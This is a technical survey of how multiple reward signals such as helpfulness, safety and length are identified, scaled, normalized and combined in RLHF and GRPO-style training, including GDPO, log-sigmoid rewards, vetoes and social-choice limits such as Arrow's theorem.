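Preferences depend on the plain sum, so the model has no separate weights and could at best recover the weighted objectives themselves.

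Drago and colleagues prove how much noisy comparisons can determine. They assume that each utility is a linear function of known features of the options, and that the comparisons are varied enough, with at least one feature difference appearing in two sizes. Under these assumptions, the answers determine α, β and the sum of the objectives. The answers determine how each option's utilities deviate from their average only up to a common multiplier, because doubling all the deviations and halving γ leaves every probability the same.

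Suppose x is better than y by 3 on the first objective and worse by 1 on the second. The average difference is 1, and the deviations from it are 2 and −2. Halving the deviations gives differences of 2 and 0, which fit the annotator's answers just as well once γ is doubled. So the answers can't show whether choosing x involves any loss on the second objective.

With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which is which. Nothing in the answers labels one of them "safety". With three or more, the analyst can also rotate the deviations, and infinitely many rotations fit equally well. One of them replaces each utility with twice the option's average minus that utility:

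| Option | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0, 0) | (−1, 2, 2) |
| Q | (0, 3, 0) | (2, −1, 2) |
| R | (0, 0, 3) | (2, 2, −1) |
| S | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

For any two options, their differences have the same sum and standard deviation in both solutions, so the probabilities of all four answers are also the same. But P is at least as good as S on every objective in the first solution and worse on one objective in the second.

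Finding even one of these solutions can be hard. Drago and colleagues show that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss. Swapping two incomparable options leaves them incomparable, so the answer "incomparable" is likely at both δ and −δ but unlikely at the midpoint, where the options are equal. An optimiser may therefore stop at a local minimum. The bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. They give a method that avoids this for two objectives.

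### What remains of Pareto optimality

A developer might not need the true objectives if training on the learned ones still gives Pareto-optimal policies, which depends on the weights. Suppose the first solution in the table gives the true objectives and the developer has learned the second. Equal weights are safe because the learned objectives have the same sum as the true ones. Learned weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are equivalent to true weights of about 0.17, 0.37 and 0.47. This reverses the order of importance, but all the weights are positive, so the best policy is still Pareto optimal. Putting all the weight on the first learned objective is equivalent to true weights of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which reward the policy for doing badly on the first true objective.

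The general guarantee assumes that the developer fixes γ at or above its true value. With d objectives, a policy is then Pareto optimal if the learned weights lie within 1/√(d(d − 1)) of equal weights, which is 0.41 for three objectives. The two unequal sets of weights above lie at distances of 0.22 and 0.82, so only the nearer one qualifies. Beyond that distance, the guarantee for three objectives is only approximate, and another policy could improve every objective at once by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With more than three objectives, there is no guarantee beyond the distance, which shrinks as objectives are added.

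The problem is much easier with two objectives, because any weights on the learned objectives correspond to non-negative weights on the true ones. But if the learned deviations are half their true size, the developer can reach only true weights between 0.25 and 0.75, and will miss the policies at either end.

Asking annotators for more information can remove the ambiguity. Separate questions about helpfulness and safety label the objectives from the start, but the objectives then lose their common unit. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives the annotator a list of weights with each pair and asks for a preference under those weights. Drago and colleagues grant that this resolves the ambiguity, but object that the annotator must be able to put numbers on the objectives. The method also takes the weights as input, so it can't reveal what weights the annotator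 would have used.

### Annotators with different weights

Both designs so far treat the choices as one person's. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) try to recover a whole set of weight vectors, along with hidden rewards on several objectives. They represent the weights as a convex cone, a set that contains every positive multiple and every mixture of its members. They call the cone "Pareto-identifiable" if, with enough comparisons, some estimate of it will probably have every weight vector within a small angle of one in the true cone.

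The definition doesn't require the estimate to cover the whole true cone. Suppose half the annotators weight helpfulness and safety 0.8 to 0.2 and the other half 0.2 to 0.8. The true cone includes every mixture of the two, so an estimate containing only equal weights satisfies the definition with no error, although no annotator has those weights. In one of the paper's examples, the admissible weights are all non-negative ones that sum to 1, so any guess from that set satisfies the definition without any comparisons.

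The theorem accompanying the definition has a narrower basis than the name suggests. Its proof uses logistic regression on the differences between the options' reward vectors, so it assumes those vectors are known. Weights on hidden rewards would not be identifiable. The proof also assumes that a single weight vector governs the preferences. To obtain a cone, it combines estimates from subsets of the data that are supposed to cover the cone's extreme directions, but it gives no method for finding these subsets when the labels are anonymous.

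The argument does support the claim that, in the first design, regression recovers the weights if the scores are known, one rater's choices follow the logistic model with a known noise level, and the score differences vary in every direction. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

The main experiment tests roughly that by simulating preferences about a thermostat that trades energy efficiency against comfort, with true weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The average estimate over 20 runs was 0.232 and 0.768. In a separate comparison, the method's total error in the weights was 0.136, against 0.139 for plain logistic regression. Its advantage was producing a range of policies instead of one. But the range came from refitting the regression on resampled data, so it reflects uncertainty about a single set of weights and should narrow as the data grow,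 whereas disagreement between people wouldn't.

### What pooled choices hide

Pooling annotators who disagree hides their disagreement and distorts the estimated weights. Suppose half of them have a weight of 4 on safety and half have 0, while everyone has a weight of 2 on helpfulness, so the average weights are equal. When two responses differ only by 1 in safety, the first half choose the safer one 98% of the time and the second half 50%, which makes 74% overall, or log-odds of 1.05. When the responses differ only by 1 in helpfulness, the log-odds are 2. A regression on such pairs would give safety about half the weight of helpfulness, only because people disagree about safety.

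Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that with at least two types of annotator, anonymous comparisons don't generally determine how responses rank by average reward. One remedy is to have every type label the same pair and keep only the pairs on which they agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds among those pairs equal the sum of the types' gaps. In the example the sum is 4, which gives the correct average of 2 per type. However, this method discards every disagreement, and they prove that with more than three types, a broad class of methods that train the policy directly can't avoid doing so. In a test with three simulated types who liked different lengths, a reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of cases, and one trained on unanimous labels in 93.9%.

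*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers a single pair on which anonymous annotators split evenly. The same split could arise because everyone is guessing, because there are two firm camps, or because everyone wants to abstain but is forced to choose. Asking each person the same question twice separates the first two cases, because people in firm camps repeat their answers and people who are guessing often don't. In the safety example, two different annotators disagree 38% of the time, while one annotator asked twice gives different answers 27% of the time. The 11-point difference measures lasting disagreement between annotators. This calculation assumes that, for a given person, the second answer is independent of the first, which is doubtful if people remember what they said. An option to abstain reveals the third case directly.

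Analysts can also show people three responses and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's utilities for different responses follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. If all responses are equally good on average, every pairwise choice is 50–50 whatever the correlations, so pairwise choices can't identify the correlations. With three responses, two that appeal to the same people split their supporters. If those two are nearly interchangeable, the third wins about half the time, whereas it would win a third of the time if the utilities were independent with equal spread. The paper proves that best-of-three choices identify the average utilities and the correlations once the analyst fixes an origin and a unit.

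Known scores make the problem easier again. In the safety example, a gap of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0.80, more than half of the 1.05 for a gap of 1. With a single weight, the log-odds would be proportional to the gap, so this departure from proportionality is a sign that people's weights differ. It is weak evidence by itself, since with one criterion a different noise distribution could produce the same pattern. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) reports a proof by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari that, under suitable conditions, choices in such a model identify the whole distribution of weights. It adds that the share of people whose weight lies below a given number is only "irregularly" identified, so estimates of that share can't improve at the usual rate as data accumulate. In a more general model of binary choice, *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary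 choice models* (2009) has to set the length of every person's weight vector to 1, so only the ratios between weights are informative.

### Weights from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers infer weights from an expert's behaviour rather than from comparisons. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls identifiability central to this approach because many objectives can explain the same behaviour.

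Suppose a driver can take one of three routes, with scores for speed and safety of A(3, 0), B(2, 2) and C(0, 3), and always takes B. This choice is consistent with any weights where neither is more than twice the other. It is also consistent with weights of zero, since all routes then tie. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes the same problem for methods that look for weights under which the best policy matches the expert's average totals on each score.

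*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell proposed in 2000 to get a single answer by choosing the reward that makes the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives by the largest margin. If the driver's two weights must sum to 1, this rule sets each to 0.5. The driver's behaviour is consistent with any value from 1/3 to 2/3, so the choice of 0.5 comes from the rule.

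A driver who sometimes takes another route reveals more. If the shares are 10% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C, and the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total, the log-odds give two equations:

- B over A: −w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.79
- B over C: 2w₁ − w₂ = 0.69

The only solution is a weight of 1.06 on speed and 1.43 on safety, in units of the driver's noise. As with regression on choices, these weights apply to the scores as given.

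Behaviour over many steps leaves more room. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the full set of rewards that explain one noisy policy. For any function ν of the state and time that is zero at the end, the following reward fits:

reward = log-probability of the action + ν(current state) − discount × expected ν(next state)

Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known scores usually removes most of this freedom. The weights are unique if no combination of the scores has the form of the two ν terms. A score for progress towards a destination can have that form. If every trip ends at the destination and later rewards are not discounted, total progress is the same on every route, so the driver's choices carry no information about the weight on progress.

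## Setting a scale by convention during training

An analyst can report a range of weights, but a training run needs a single total reward for each response. Developers seldom have the overall preferences that would give helpfulness and safety a common scale, so they set one by convention. That convention determines what each weight means, so changing it can have the same effect as changing the weights.

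### Raw sums

The simplest convention is to take each reward model's units at face value. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the objective for a policy π as

w₁ × (average of r₁) + … + w_d × (average of r_d) − f(π)

The averages run over prompts and the policy's responses, f is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Adding a separate constant to a signal for each prompt still has no effect, but multiplying one signal by a constant changes the trade-off.

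Rescaling a signal changes its effective weight even when the weights must sum to 1. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and a developer multiplies the first signal by 10. The total becomes 5r₁ + 0.5r₂, or about 5.5(0.91r₁ + 0.09r₂). Training on this total is equivalent to training on the original signals with weights of 0.91 and 0.09 and the penalty divided by 5.5.

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) calls the weighted sum the most natural extension of RLHF to several objectives, and reads a higher weight as a higher preference for that objective. This reading works for comparing two runs that use the same signals, but not for comparing two weights in one run.

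### Dividing by the standard deviation

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response a number called its advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. To compute advantages from several reward signals, developers usually add up each response's signals, subtract the group's average total, and divide by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

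This removes the unit of the total but not the units of the separate signals. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arena-T2I Hard* that the signal with the highest variance within the group dominates the total, which makes the weights extremely hard to tune. Dividing each signal by its own standard deviation before adding them avoids this. Each weight then refers to a gain of one standard deviation, so its meaning depends on which responses the developer used to calculate the standard deviation. Those responses may come from a fixed calibration set, the current batch of prompts, or a single prompt.

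Suppose a developer normalizes each criterion's scores separately for each prompt and weights the criteria equally. One prompt is a question about medicine doses, and another is a request for a bread recipe. Helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 on both prompts, while safety scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the medicine prompt and 0.1 on the bread prompt. On each prompt, response P scores 0.5 higher than response Q on helpfulness and 0.2 lower on safety.

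| | Medicine prompt | Bread prompt |
|---|---|---|
| P's lead on helpfulness, after division | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q's lead on safety, after division | 0.2 | 2 |
| Winner | P, by 0.3 | Q, by 1.5 |
| Raw safety that makes up for losing 0.1 of raw helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Although the weights are the same, a given raw gap in safety scores now counts ten times as much in the trade-off for bread as for medicine. This is probably harmful here. Bread recipes hardly differ in safety, so their scores may vary only because the reward model is imprecise.

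If the noise is equally large on all prompts, Bradley–Terry comparisons determine rewards up to an unknown additive constant for each prompt. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation then discards information that the comparisons supplied. This division would make sense if each prompt had its own unknown multiplier.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation over the whole batch keeps the trade-off rate the same for every prompt. However, variation in the unknown constants between prompts increases that standard deviation. If a safety model's constants vary widely, dividing by its batch standard deviation gives little weight to the safety differences within each prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average reward before calculating the standard deviation avoids this.

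### Ranks and quantiles

A developer who trusts only how a signal ranks responses can replace each score with its quantile, the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Quantiles stay the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores, even one that differs between prompts. A signal's weight is then the value of going from the bottom of the reference model's range on that signal to the top.

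The gaps between levels now depend on the reference model. Take the three options from the first section, A(3,1), B(2,2) and C(1,3), with equal weights of 1. If the reference model is weak, 95% of its responses might score between levels 1 and 2 on each signal and the rest between 2 and 3. The three levels then become 0, 0.95 and 1, and B wins with 1.9 against 1 for each of the others. If a stronger reference model has 95% of its responses between levels 2 and 3, the levels become 0, 0.05 and 1, and B comes last with 0.1.

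Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use a similar convention to train models for creative writing, with the other responses in the group as the reference. A frozen copy of the initial model compares the responses in pairs, one criterion at a time, and each response's score is the share of the others that it beats. In a group of five, every win adds 0.25, however narrow it is. (Adding such scores across criteria amounts to a voting rule.)

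The weights follow a schedule in which a new criterion joins every 100 steps and gets half the total weight, while the older ones share the other half equally. The second criterion's weight, for example, falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and then to 1/6 as others join, which reflects when it joined rather than how much it matters. In a human evaluation, the trained model beat the original 70.5% of the time. This result supports the schedule as a way to train, but it doesn't measure the criteria's relative importance.

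### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues proposed a scale based on probabilities in 2024. They call a response good on a criterion if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the two scores and σ is the model's logistic function. They then replace the score with the logarithm of that chance:

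u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The logarithm follows from the goal of training, which is a model that produces responses as if someone had sampled from the starting model and kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, this filtering multiplies each response's starting probability by its chance of being good. Training multiplies the starting probability by exp(u/γ), as in the first section, so when the penalty strength γ is 1, u has to be the logarithm of that chance.

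With several criteria, the goal is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements on different criteria are independent given the prompt and response, the probabilities of meeting each criterion multiply and their logarithms add. The sum of the transformed signals is then the logarithm of the probability that the response meets every criterion.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the separate signals don't determine the chance that a response is good on every criterion without the independence assumption. Suppose one response has a 0.7 chance of being good on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 0.5 and 0.99. Under independence, their chances of being good on both are 0.49 and 0.495, so the second ranks higher. Without independence, the first response's chance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 and the second's from 0.49 to 0.5, so the first might be much better.

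The transformation makes the weaker criterion count for more. A small increase in a raw score raises u by 1 − p times that increase, where p is the chance of being good. At chances of 0.45 and 0.99, a small gain on the first criterion counts 55 times as much as an equal gain on the second (0.55/0.01). The effect resembles that of a Choquet integral with complementary criteria, but the model is still additive because each term depends on only one criterion. The trade-off rate changes smoothly, without a jump where two levels match.

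According to Wang and colleagues, combining the terms with weights other than 1 has no clear motivation or interpretation. A whole-number weight can be interpreted, since a weight of 2 on safety gives the chance of passing two independent safety judgements and one helpfulness judgement, but a developer would rarely want exactly that. Wang and colleagues adjust the reference responses instead. If a response is 2 points above the helpfulness reference, an extra point of helpfulness is worth about 0.12 at the margin. Raising the reference by 2 points increases this to 0.5.

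Choosing the reference is another way to set the trade-off. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and estimated the quantiles of their scores. When they ran RLHF with both criteria, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile, partly because the best plain weighted sum had put 0.6 of the weight on helpfulness.

The transformed sum produced responses that exceeded the starting model's median on both criteria more often than the best of nine plain weighted sums did. This held in RLHF and when choosing the best of up to 191 sampled responses. Like the transformation, this measure favors responses that are good on both criteria, so the result shows that the method does what it was designed to do, but not that users want the same thing.

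The probability scale has an observable meaning, because anyone can check how often annotators prefer a response to the reference. But Whitfill and Slocum's objection to choice frequencies implies that a 90% chance of being preferred on spelling needn't be as valuable as the same chance on medical safety.

| Convention | Rescalings of one signal that change nothing | What its weight multiplies |
|---|---|---|
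| Raw sum | A constant for each prompt | One raw unit |
| Standard deviation across prompts | One multiplier and one constant | One standard deviation in the batch or calibration set |
| Standard deviation within a prompt | A multiplier and a constant for each prompt | One standard deviation among the responses to that prompt |
| Quantile | Any strictly increasing one, for each prompt | The reference model's whole range |
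| Log-sigmoid | A constant for each prompt | The logarithm of the chance of beating the reference |

### GDPO: normalizing before adding

In NVIDIA's *GDPO* (January 2026), the most detailed study of per-prompt normalization, Liu, Dong and colleagues object to GRPO's practice of normalizing the summed reward. Suppose two responses to a prompt are each scored 0 or 1 on two signals. GRPO assigns them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so a response that satisfies both signals gets no more credit than one that satisfies only one.

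Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), has three steps:

1. For each signal, subtract the average over the responses to the prompt and divide by their standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the weights and add them up.
3. Subtract the batch average from these sums and divide by their standard deviation across the batch.

Before the third step, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 for totals of 0 and 1, and −1.41 and 1.41 for totals of 0 and 2. The third step keeps the update size stable as developers add signals. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

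GRPO's fault affects how much one prompt counts relative to another. Within a prompt, GRPO divides all the totals by the same number, which changes neither their order nor the trade-off rate between signals. GDPO changes both because it divides each signal by a different number.

GDPO also doesn't recover every distinction that Liu and colleagues credit it with. In one of their examples, three responses each total 1. The first two satisfy only the first signal, and the third satisfies only the second. GRPO assigns all three an advantage of 0, and Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would assign nonzero advantages. Each signal's advantage is nonzero on its own, but with equal weights the two cancel for every response.

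Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on the tool-calling task from the first section, where format is scored 0 or 1 and correctness from −3 to 3. They trained two Qwen2.5 models five times with each method. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's average accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher than GRPO's, and its share of correctly formatted outputs was 0.6 points higher.

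A GRPO variant that skips the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy on the smaller model but never produced the correct format. The narrow range of the format signal can't fully explain the format failure, because ordinary GRPO adds the same raw scores and did learn the format.

The second experiment used mathematics problems, with one signal for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each cell below gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, followed by the share of responses over the limit:

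| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, though each model became less accurate than before training. On the four other benchmarks, GDPO always had fewer responses over the limit, but for the two larger models GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate.

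In a third experiment, on programming with three reward signals, the two methods' programs passed about the same share of tests. GDPO's programs had fewer bugs on all four benchmarks, and fewer of its responses were too long.

### When lowering a weight changes little

Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights could make correctness the priority. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight should have allowed more long responses. But at 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the length limit shifted by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. The share clearly rose under both methods only at 0.25.

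They attribute this to difficulty, since staying short is much easier than solving the problem. The models reached nearly full scores for length within about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness dropped at first.

Normalization may have contributed to the weights' small effect under GDPO. Suppose 15 of the 16 responses to a prompt are within the length limit and 8 are correct. The standard deviations are 0.25 for length and 0.52 for correctness, so after division, being within the limit is worth 4 and being correct is worth 1.94. A short wrong answer still beats a long correct one, by 2 to 1.94, when the length weight is 0.5, but loses when the weight is 0.25. Normalization can't be the full explanation, because the weights had just as little effect under GRPO, which doesn't rescale the signals separately.

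The solution was to change the reward so that a response earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct. On AIME, this raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, but also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long responses, as expected, on both AIME and an easier benchmark.

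The trained model's behaviour depended on each signal's units and spread, how easy each signal was to improve, and whether the length reward required a correct answer. The original weights of 1 and 0.5 therefore don't show that correctness mattered twice as much as length in the trained model.

### Later uses of separate normalization

Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues use it to train an image generator on visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt. Training on either signal alone lowered the score on the other, but training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and appeal by 3.5%.

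In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) normalize accuracy and speed separately for language models that write several tokens at once. They keep a prompt only if the speeds of its responses differ by at least a set amount and at least one answer is correct. They use this filter to avoid uninformative prompts, but it also keeps normalization from magnifying tiny differences in speed. Normalization alone didn't protect accuracy, and they added a separate loss that trains the model on its own correct answers.

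*ORPG* keeps the signals separate for longer. It calculates a gradient for each one, the direction to change the model's parameters to improve that signal, and then combines the gradients. If two gradients point in broadly similar directions but one is four times as long, plain addition gives it four times the influence. ORPG reduces this ratio to between 2 (the square root of 4) and 4. Doubling a signal's weight therefore less than doubles its relative influence.

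When the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other. When the correctness and length gradients conflict in mathematics, it removes only the opposing part of the length gradient. It also compares lengths only among correct responses, much as Liu and colleagues do with their conditioned reward.

| Mathematics, limit of 8,192 tokens | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
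|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 59.4% | 1,392 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| Full ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 |

Simply adding the gradients already gave most of the gain over GRPO, so how the method handles length probably mattered more than how it reconciles gradients. Reconciliation mattered more for helpfulness and harmlessness, raising the helpfulness score from 5.19 to 5.59 and the harmlessness score from 6.70 to 6.90.

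In these tests GDPO was less accurate than GRPO and gave shorter answers, whereas Liu and colleagues found it better on both measures on AIME. Their training runs lasted 500 steps rather than 100 and differed in other ways, so the advantage they report may not carry over to other set-ups.

### Gates and vetoes

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use three main signals: a Bradley–Terry model of people's preferences, a checklist of requested content, and a constraint score that penalizes unwanted additions. They standardize each signal over the batch and give it a weight of 1. They also use gates, which switch a signal on or off, and vetoes, which cancel the credit from another signal.

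The gate applies the constraint score only to prompts that call for strict adherence. A request for a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, leaves room for additions such as flowers, so the score isn't applied. A language model labels each prompt as strict or not, and its labels matched human labels 89.5% of the time. In comparisons scored by an AI judge, the trained model's images beat the original model's 64.2% of the time with the gate and 60.5% without it.

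The veto deals with images that exploit the preference model, such as those with garbled text that nobody requested. If a detector finds such a fault, a positive preference score becomes 0 and a negative score stays the same. An image gets no bonus for avoiding the fault. The win rate was 63.5% with the veto and 52.6% when the detectors' outputs were instead added as another reward. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

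Unlike a sum, a veto depends on where 0 is on the preference scale. Here 0 is the batch average, but the preference model's scores include an unknown constant for each prompt. Suppose a faulty image scores 0.5 and a clean one 0.2, and they tie on everything else. The veto lowers the faulty image's score to 0, so the clean one wins. If the prompt's constant were lower by 1, the scores would be −0.5 and −0.8. The veto would then do nothing and the faulty image would win, although the same human votes fit both versions. Measuring preference relative to the average for each prompt would solve this.

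### No Choquet integral in RLHF

No published RLHF system appears to combine its reward signals with a Choquet integral. Most use weighted sums, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes existing multi-objective methods as relying on linear aggregation, explicit reward models, or both. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws on fuzzy group decision-making, a related field in which capacities are called fuzzy measures, but uses it to reconcile different people's preferences.

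Conditioned rewards and vetoes are the nearest practice, and some can be rewritten as Choquet integrals. With both weights at 1, the conditioned length reward gives a total of 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a long correct one and 2 for a short correct one. Half of that total is

0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × min(correctness, brevity)

where brevity is 1 within the length limit and 0 otherwise. This is a Choquet integral with a capacity of 0.5 for correctness alone and 0 for brevity alone.

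That is less informative than it looks. When every signal is 0 or 1, any total that never falls as a signal rises can be rewritten this way, because the capacity only lists the score of each combination and there are no intermediate levels to match.

The veto has the same form but uses a richer signal. Let d be 0 if a detector finds a fault, and higher than any preference score otherwise. The preference score after the veto is min(preference, d), so a fault corresponds to an average preference score. The developers chose this match when they set the veto's threshold at 0, whereas in Timonin's theory an analyst infers such a match from jumps in a rater's trade-off rate.

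The gate, by contrast, depends on the prompt and not on the level of another signal. It changes the constraint score's weight from one prompt to the next, but within each prompt that score still enters additively.

### A rescaling check

A developer who had to choose a convention can still test which conclusions depend on it. The developer lists the rescalings that each signal's data allow, applies several of them, including fairly extreme ones, and ranks saved responses again.

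Suppose helpfulness comes from Bradley–Terry comparisons, so that the ratios of its gaps are fixed but its unit isn't comparable with that of safety. Safety comes from labels with four ordered levels, so any increasing numbers will do. Four responses to one prompt have these scores and totals, with weights of 1:

| Response (helpfulness, safety) | Face value | Helpfulness doubled | Safety level 3 counted as 3.8 |
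|---|---|---|---|
| P (2.0, 2) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Q (1.2, 3) | 4.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| R (0.5, 4) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| S (0.4, 1) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Each column has a different winner, so the data don't support the claim that R is best. They do support the claim that S is worst, because every other response beats it on both signals. The developer can also report that, with evenly spaced safety levels, R wins as long as helpfulness counts for less than 1.33 times its face value.

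Normalization can make this check too easy to pass. GDPO divides out any multiplier, so doubling a signal before training has almost no effect. When a signal is always 0 or 1, GDPO removes the effect of any increasing rescaling, but the value of a short response still depends on how many others in the group are short. The developer should therefore also vary the convention, for example by replacing per-prompt standard deviations with batch-level ones or by choosing a different reference model.

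Re-ranking saved responses takes little compute, but it can't show how rescaling would affect training, as the example of the length weights showed. The developer should retrain with the few rescalings that change the ranking most. The trained models should all be equally far from the starting model, because doubling every signal has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from it. Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds to separate the effect of rescaling from chance. The developer can then report, for each conclusion, which rescalings and conventions they tried and which reversed it.

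## Combining signals without a common scale

When each plausible convention puts a different response first and the developer has no reason to prefer one, the developer can discard the scores and keep only each signal's ranking of the responses. The problem then becomes an election, with signals as voters and responses as candidates. Arrow and Raynaud, in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, treated industrial decisions this way when the criteria conflict or have no common measure.

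Majority voting is the obvious rule, but it can fail with only three signals and three responses. Suppose the signals rank the responses as follows, best first:

- Helpfulness: A, B, C
- Safety: B, C, A
- Style: C, A, B

Two of the three signals rank response A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. A knockout contest doesn't resolve this cycle, because whichever response enters last wins.

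Such cycles occur in real data. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated metrics as voters and language models as candidates on a benchmark with 57 subjects. In formal logic, accuracy ranked GPT-4 first, then Qwen1.5, then GPT-3.5. Response time ranked them Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and output length ranked them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. The researchers searched sets of three metrics for cycles and found one in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they were looking for cycles, this count doesn't measure how often a given set of three metrics produces one.

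### Arrow's theorem for criteria

Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no other rule based on rankings escapes the difficulty entirely. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, give the theorem with a short proof. Put in terms of signals, it says that with at least three responses and at least two signals, no rule meets all these conditions:

- Universality: the rule works for every combination of rankings.
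- Transitivity: the result is a complete ranking, possibly with ties.
- Unanimity: if every signal puts A above B, so does the result.
- Independence: the overall order of A and B depends only on how each signal orders A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: no single signal always decides.

The proof uses the cycle above. A set of signals prevails on A over B if the result puts A above B when every signal in the set does and every other signal does the opposite. Such a set also decides between A and any third response C, meaning that the result puts A above C whenever every signal in the set does, however the other signals rank the two. Suppose every signal in the set ranks A above B and B above C, while every other signal ranks B above both A and C. The result puts A above B because the set prevails, and B above C because the signals are unanimous, so it puts A above C. By independence, it would still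 do so if the signals ranked B differently. Repeating the argument shows that the set decides every pair.

Take the smallest set that prevails on some pair, say A over B, and suppose it has more than one signal. Let one of its signals rank the options A, B, C, the rest of the set C, A, B, and all signals outside it B, C, A. The combined ranking puts A above B. It can't put C above B, because only the rest of the set does, and that smaller set would then prevail. So B is at least as high as C, which puts A above C. But only the one signal ranks A above C, so it prevails alone, and the set wasn't the smallest. The smallest set therefore has one member, which is a dictator.

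### Which comparisons open which rules

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 how much the result depends on discarding the scores. He kept the scores but required the overall ranking to stay the same whenever they are rescaled without changing the information they carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the main cases as they apply to people's welfare. The table restates them for reward signals and adds the product rule.

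| What the developer knows | Rescalings that must change nothing | A rule this allows |
|---|---|---|
| The order on each signal | A different increasing one for each signal | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Ratios of gaps on each signal | A different multiplier and constant for each | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Which levels match across signals | The same increasing one for all | Minimum |
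| Which gaps match across signals | One shared multiplier, separate constants | Sum |
| A pass mark on each signal | A different increasing one for each that keeps the pass mark | Fewest failures, with one signal breaking ties |
| A true zero on each signal, with positive scores | A different multiplier for each | Product |

Surprisingly, Sen's result in the second row means that a developer could measure helpfulness gaps and safety gaps perfectly, for instance with lotteries on each criterion, and still be no better off than with rankings alone, because the developer still wouldn't know how the signals compare with each other. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), Roberts, and d'Aspremont and Gevers, later characterised the rules that each degree of comparability allows.

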